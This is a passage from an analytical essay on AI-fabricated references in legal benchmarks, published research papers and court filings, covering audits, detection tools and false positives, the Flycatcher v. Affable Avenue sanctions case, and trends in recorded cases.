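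The high scores for case verification have a different cause. The task tests reading more than memory. In the published example, the question first names the right case, a Utah decision about an estate, and then asks whether the lawyer can cite a Kansas hospital case for the same principle. A model can reject the Kansas case and copy the correct name from the question. This would explain how Mistral-7B, a small model that recovered almost no citations, got the top score of 96.

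In case matching, a model gets 40 points for naming the wrong case. Eighteen of the 21 models scored between 34 and 44, about what they would get if every answer were wrong. The expected answer is the source case itself, but the question is worded as a request for precedents on similar issues, so a model that followed the wording would usually lose points.

### o4-mini, gpt-5-mini and the 400-token limit

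Chen and colleagues limited answers to 400 tokens, or about 300 words. An ordinary chat model can fit perhaps 20 citations into that. If the court cited 40 cases, 20 correct citations would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%, for a score of 67. The limit lowers the highest possible score, but not enough to explain scores below 7.

The 400-token output limit could affect reasoning models much more. OpenAI's API counts hidden reasoning towards the limit, so a model that uses all 400 tokens for reasoning returns no answer. Chen and colleagues made an exception where a company's API required a different setting, but they don't say whether reasoning models had a higher limit.

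Running out of tokens before answering might explain gpt-5-mini's odd results. It scored 1.8 on retrieval, below both o4-mini (5.7) and the older gpt-4o-mini (2.4), which doesn't reason. An empty answer scores zero, but it also names no case, so it lowers the misleading-answer rate. gpt-5-mini had the lowest misleading-answer rate of all the models, which may partly be due to empty answers rather than caution.

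gpt-5-mini's 74 for case matching is harder to interpret. If each answer was either exactly right (100 points) or a wrong case (40 points), it named the right case 57% of the time, far more often than any other model. But the same arithmetic gives 22% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a tiny reasoning model that can hardly know more case law than Llama-3.1-70B, which scored below 40. Something in the grading seems to have favoured certain reasoning models on this task. Perhaps GPT-4o-mini gave partial credit to unfinished answers that discussed the facts at length.

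The results for o4-mini look more normal. Whatever limit applied to it, it had the second-best retrieval score of the 21 models, more than twice that of gpt-4o-mini. This is mild evidence that a reasoning model can recall at least as many cases as an ordinary model of the same class, though the two models also differ in other ways. But o4-mini named at least one case in 96.9% of its failures, and it abstained just as rarely on SimpleQA.

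## Fabrications in published papers and court filings

Published papers contain many more invented references than they did in 2023, and judges have written far more decisions about invented references in court filings. Both increases happened even though, on most tests, recent models invent a smaller share of their references than GPT-3.5 did.

### The Lancet audit

Maxim Topaz, who led the test of 26 models on biomedical passages, began looking for fabrications in print after one got into his own writing. He told 林 (*AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, 2026) that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and had checked the references because he knew chatbots make them up. A journal editor still questioned one, which turned out not to exist.

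Topaz and colleagues published an audit of references as a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to The Decoder, it covered 2.47 million papers from January 2023 to February 2026 in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. Software checked 97.1 million references and flagged 4,046 as fabricated, in 2,810 papers. Topaz and colleagues say these had plausible titles, but the cited papers did not exist and the identifiers led to unrelated papers. In one paper on bladder surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

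In October 2026 the group published a similar audit of science and engineering papers in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The table's yearly rates for biomedicine come from Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), and those for the other fields come from Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026).

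| | Biomedicine | Science and engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Papers checked | 2.47 million | 500,000 |
| References checked | 97.1 million | 21.6 million |
| Papers affected, 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 1 in 1,600 |
| Papers affected, 2025 | 1 in 458 | 1 in 650 |
| Papers affected, early 2026 | 1 in 277 | 1 in 435 |
| Flags that people confirmed | about 91% | 85.8% |

The share of biomedical papers with a fabricated reference rose about tenfold. News reports often give a rise of more than twelvefold, but that is the increase in the rate of fabricated references, which went from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026.

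Both audits could have missed many fabricated references. According to Practical Neurology, the validation of the *Lancet* audit estimated how many flags were correct, but not how many fabrications the software missed. The audit also left out references without a PubMed number. A nonexistent paper has no PubMed number of its own, so the software could catch a fabricated reference only if it carried another paper's number. The science and engineering audit has the same weakness because it checked only references with a DOI.

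Neither audit can establish who or what invented a reference. Possible causes include careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct, and paper mills, which sell ready-made research papers.

### An estimate that includes references without identifiers

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references, with or without identifiers, in 2.5 million papers. They are a different group from the one that tested date limits. The papers came from a 10% sample of PubMed Central and from three preprint servers, where researchers post work before peer review: arXiv (mostly mathematics, physics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities).

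Their program first looked up each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of the references. GPT-4o-mini then removed entries that weren't academic works. A second search with cleaned-up titles left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, the program searched Google Scholar and accepted a title if it found a matching record or several papers that cited the same work.

Many of the references still unmatched after this are real, so the researchers didn't label any single one as fabricated. They compared the unmatched share with its pre-ChatGPT level, which had been fairly stable until late 2022. If 1% of references had been unmatched in 2021 and 1.3% in 2025, for example, they would estimate that 0.3% of the 2025 references were hallucinated.

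By August 2025, an estimated 0.21% of references on bioRxiv were hallucinated, as were 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trends continued through December, the four collections gained about 147,000 of them in 2025.

The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about when OpenAI released GPT-4o. That model invented far fewer references than GPT-3.5 in both the biomedical and legal comparisons. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay reflects the arrival of AI search and research assistants, which made it easier to use software to find references as well as polish prose. They saw no sign of the rise levelling off by the end of their data.

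The method's main weakness is that it treats every increase in unmatched references since 2022 as hallucination. A 2025 paper, for instance, cites many works from 2025, which indexes may have been slow to add. But papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references, which slow indexing alone wouldn't obviously cause. The program may also miss an invented paper that several authors have cited, because Google Scholar would list it.

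### Why the counts differ so much

Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were 8,140 hallucinated references in PubMed Central alone in August 2025, twice as many as the *Lancet* audit found in more than three years.

The PubMed numbers probably explain most of this difference. The *Lancet* audit found only the invented references that carried a real paper's PubMed number, which may be a small minority of all invented references, so its total is better read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' estimate covers more kinds of fabrication but depends on ordinary matching errors having stayed constant.

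The studies also differ on which fields have higher rates. Zhao and colleagues found higher rates in computer science than in physics, while Topaz's group found 25.6 affected papers per 10,000 in physics and 11.1 in computer science. The DOI requirement could again explain the difference, because computer scientists often cite conference papers and preprints without one.

The studies also differ on how the fabrications are spread. Zhao and colleagues argue that a few bad papers don't cause most of the problem. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to 10%) grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched grew by only 0.1 points. But in the science and engineering audit, 27 of the 619 affected papers contained more than a third of all the fabricated references. Both findings can be true, since most affected papers in that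 audit had only one or two. If 18 of a paper's 30 references are invented, probably nobody read the bibliography, whereas a single invented reference may be the result of carelessness.

### Who cites papers that don't exist

Zhao and colleagues compared papers containing unmatched references with others from the same field and month. Authors who cited hallucinated works had published fewer papers before 2023, by 62% on arXiv, 73% on SSRN and 27% in PubMed Central. On SSRN, about half had no earlier publications. These figures are for the last-named author, who in many fields is the senior one, but the pattern was similar for authors listed in other positions.

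Newcomers know less of the literature, so an invented title is less likely to look wrong to them. Small teams also had higher rates of invented references than large ones, perhaps because fewer people read the reference list. The researchers most likely to introduce invented references had greatly increased their output, and by 2025 they were publishing about as much as other researchers.

When the authors named in an invented reference were real people, they tended to be prominent, with 69% more publications than those named in comparable real references. This fits tests in which models favored well-known work.

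Editors and moderators catch few of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who aren't asked to check bibliographies. They also examined 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that were later published in journals and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. Another study by Topaz's group found that fabricated references are nevertheless about half as common in peer-reviewed medical papers as on the preprint server medRxiv. If reviewers remove only about 15% of them, most of that difference must arise because papers with fabricated references are less likely to be published.

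### Machine learning conferences and false alarms

Even machine learning researchers have published papers with invented references. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports that GPTZero, which sells AI detection software, checked all 4,841 papers accepted after peer review at the NeurIPS 2025 conference and found fabricated references in 53 of them (1.1%). Kyunghyun Cho, a leading AI researcher at New York University, publicly apologised for invented references in a NeurIPS paper he co-authored, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing*.

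Xu and colleagues ran their program on 56,381 papers from eight AI and computer security conferences between 2020 and 2025. It flagged 2,530 of about 2.2 million references as potentially problematic, or roughly one in 870. Some of these must be ordinary errors, since some of the papers predate ChatGPT.

ICLR, another large machine learning conference, ran an automatic reference checker on its 2026 submissions and rejected papers with confirmed hallucinations. It also reported a significant rate of false positives, meaning real references that the checker flagged.

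False positives are hard to avoid when fabrications are rare. Kim and colleagues tested checkers on 2,526 references, some real and some with invented or altered details. The models and a simple DOI lookup wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 70.2% of the real references. The best combination ran the researchers' own software first, then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the doubtful cases. It caught 99% of the invented or altered references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the real ones, though the software had an advantage because the team developed it alongside the test.

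If a conference used this checker on 100,000 references, of which 100 were fabricated, the checker would catch 99 of them and wrongly flag about 3,700 others. Fewer than 3% of the flagged references would be fabricated. A paper with 40 correct references would have a 78% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.963⁴⁰). A conference that rejected papers without having a person check the flags would mostly reject papers with no fabricated references.

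### Reviews, guidelines and patients

Topaz's group found higher rates of fabrication in review articles, which doctors and guideline committees use to keep up with research. They warn that invented references are getting into papers that shape clinical guidelines. Nobody appears to have traced such a reference from a paper through a guideline to a patient's treatment, so the effect on patients is unknown.

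Invented references are more likely to distort narrative reviews, which summarise the literature in prose, than systematic reviews that pool trial results. Pooling requires data from each trial, and a nonexistent trial has none to extract. A narrative reviewer, however, can copy both a claim and its reference from an earlier paper. The claim may still be true, for instance if a doctor wrote it from experience and then asked a chatbot for a source.

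Topaz said 98.4% of the affected papers had not been corrected or retracted, which leaves about 45 that had. Journals had retracted two of the 619 affected science and engineering papers by the time of that audit.

When somebody does act, the punishment can be severe. Korea JoongAng Daily describes a government-funded study of China's space industry in which 17 of about 40 references had errors. The journal retracted the study, and the researcher received a three-year ban on journal publications.

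Uncorrected fabrications also make later checks harder. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only because other papers cite the listed work. A careful student who looks up an invented title may find such an entry and conclude that the paper is real.

### Court decisions about invented material

Nobody has audited millions of court filings in the same way. The usual source is a database that Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has kept since April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had 2,334 cases from dozens of countries by November 23, 2026. Eleven months earlier, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712.

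Charlotin includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Many of the decisions led only to a warning. The material includes invented cases, false quotations and misdescriptions of real cases. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were fabricated citations, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases and 20% were false quotations.

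Some entries may not involve AI. In a Missouri insurance case, the court did not believe a lawyer who blamed typing errors and poor eyesight for wrong citations. It later accepted a technical audit suggesting that a human had made the mistakes.

Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the entries in a copy of the database downloaded on October 12, 2026, which had 2,184 cases. Of the 1,492 American cases, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. In an earlier sample of 114 cases, Stanford CIS found that the lawyers overwhelmingly worked alone or in small firms.

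The database rarely identifies the software. For the 587 lawyer cases, it listed the tool as "Implied" in 321 and "Unidentified" in 145, and named a product in only 117. About 57 of those 117 entries mentioned ChatGPT or a GPT model, 14 Claude, 6 Copilot, 5 Gemini and 3 Perplexity. Between 30 and 40 mentioned products sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel.

ChatGPT's lead could simply reflect how many people use it. Since a product name doesn't identify the model or its settings, the database can't show whether reasoning models without search invent fewer cases.

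### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

In New York, the toy company Flycatcher sued Affable Avenue and other sellers for trademark infringement. In June 2025 Affable's lawyer, Steven Feldman, filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the suit. Two days later Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, emailed him a list of faulty citations. Failla recounts in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* that at least 13 of the cases did not exist and that eight real ones did not contain the words Feldman had quoted.

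Feldman replied that he had taken citations from his own collection of cases. He said he could not verify some of them because he had cancelled a database subscription that had become too expensive. He had also used tools with some AI functions to format and cross-check citations. He asked MacMull to check the corrected brief, but MacMull refused and wrote to the judge.

Judge Failla ordered Feldman to explain himself. His answer compared legal writing to the work of scribes in the library of Ashurbanipal, an ancient Assyrian king. It also contained a quotation supposedly from *Mata v. Avianca* that actually came from a law firm's article about that case.

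In August he submitted another brief, which cited "Himmelstein v. Comcast", 908 F.3d 49. That citation belongs to *United States v. Camara*, a criminal appeal. He needed a different *Himmelstein* case, which he had cited correctly in an earlier filing.

In February 2026 Failla struck out Affable's submissions and entered a default judgment against it. Affable therefore lost because of its lawyer's conduct, without a ruling on its defence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable's remedy now would be to sue the lawyer for malpractice.

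Feldman might have avoided the first 13 cases with a better model, but he knew about the problem by June and could have looked up the citation in August for free. The penalty was severe because he repeatedly failed to check and gave evasive answers, so its severity isn't evidence of how often the software invented cases.

### What the recorded total depends on

The number of fabrications on record is the product of five quantities:

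recorded fabrications = documents × citations per document × fabrication rate × share left unchecked × share detected

Here, "documents" means those in which AI supplied citations, and the "share left unchecked" is the share of invented citations that the writer fails to remove. Model developers can mainly influence the fabrication rate. The hypothetical numbers below show how that rate can halve while the total rises.

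| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with citations from AI | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Citations per document | 10 | 12 |
| Fabrication rate | 10% | 5% |
| Share left unchecked | 20% | 25% |
| Fabrications submitted | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Share detected | 5% | 8% |
| Fabrications on record | 1,000 | 2,400 |

The recorded total would have fallen to 500 if the fabrication rate alone had changed, or if the model had not improved but writers had left only 10% of the fabrications unchecked. So neither a rise nor a fall in the total shows by itself whether models have improved.

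Courts usually write one decision about a filing no matter how many invented cases it contains, which weakens the link further. For an unchecked brief with 11 independent citations, halving GPT-3.5's fabrication rate of about 25% would reduce the chance of at least one invented case only from 96% to 77%.

The five quantities also affect each other. People who rarely catch their chatbot inventing a case will probably check less often, so a better model could increase the share of citations left unchecked. Judges may also find it harder to notice a fabrication when most of the other citations are sound.

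Topaz and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working at firms, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Neither figure measures how many people let AI choose their citations. That narrower use could still grow a lot, even if nearly everybody already uses AI for something.

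Papers and court filings differ most in how fabrications are detected. The *Lancet* audit applied one program to papers from every year, so greater vigilance among editors can't explain the rise it found. In court filings, detection depends on whether a judge or the other side looks up the cases, and both have more reason to do so now than in 2023. It also depends on whether the other side has a lawyer. A Connecticut judge who fined a lawyer $500 noted that the opposing party had no lawyer who could have spotted the false citations.

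### Is the problem fading or growing?

The claim that the problem is fading rests mainly on Charlotin's quarterly counts. He recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to November 23. He largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, also reports a worldwide fall in the second and third quarters.

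The drop from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third is unlikely to be chance if the cases are independent (p is about 0.003). But counts for recent quarters are probably incomplete because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. The four counts for 2026 total 1,390 of the database's 2,334 cases, which leaves 944 from earlier years. The database had only about 712 cases in late December 2025, so he must have added roughly a quarter of those 944 later. The third quarter would need 86 more cases, or 23%, to match the first quarter's current count. Late additions could therefore remove much of the decline, although the first quarter may gain some too.

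The yearly totals, however, are rising. There were more decisions in less than 11 months of 2026 than in all previous years together. Legal Reader describes the problem as accelerating and compares 574 American cases in the first half of 2026 with 526 in all of 2025. This doesn't contradict Charlotin, since one year's total can be much higher than the previous year's even if the numbers fall from quarter to quarter.

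British cases show no decline so far. The barrister Matthew Lee's list of confirmed and suspected British cases reached 76 on September 3, 2026 (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 by October 28 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Some of the 24 additions may be older decisions that he found late.

Even a real fall in recorded cases could have causes other than better models. Lawyers may check more carefully after reading about sanctions, or judges may tire of writing about a familiar problem. It is also unclear how many cases were never noticed. Social Science Space (2026) points out that the 719 cases known at the start of the year were a tiny fraction of American litigation, and that this would probably be true even with undetected cases included.

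The evidence for growth is much stronger for published papers. Two audits found a higher rate in early 2026 than in 2025, and Zhao and colleagues found a continuing rise using a different method. This doesn't prove that the latest models are making things worse, because papers take months to write and publish, so those from early 2026 often contain references that a model supplied in 2025 or before. GPT-5.5, which invented far fewer biomedical references than its predecessors, came out in April 2026, after the periods covered by both audits.

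Court decisions also lag behind the filings they concern. Failla's judgment came more than seven months after Feldman's first brief, so decisions from the third quarter of 2026 partly reflect 2025 models. At most, the two records show that invented references in papers were still increasing in early 2026 and that court decisions about invented citations may have peaked.

To find out whether fabrications in court filings are becoming rarer, researchers would need a random sample of filings from every month, including those nobody complained about. They could look up the citations with the same software and subtract the share it fails to find in filings from before ChatGPT, as Zhao and colleagues did for papers. The old appellate briefs Liu and colleagues collected would provide a baseline for that type of filing. Sorting the results by filing date would remove the delay caused by judges.

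To separate the effect of better models from that of more careful users, researchers would need to know which model supplied the citations, whether it searched, and how many it invented before the writer checked them. Courts could ask for the product, version and settings whenever they order someone to explain a false citation. But they would also need the same details from a sample of people whose citations were all real, because otherwise a popular model would look worse than a rarely used one that invents citations more often.
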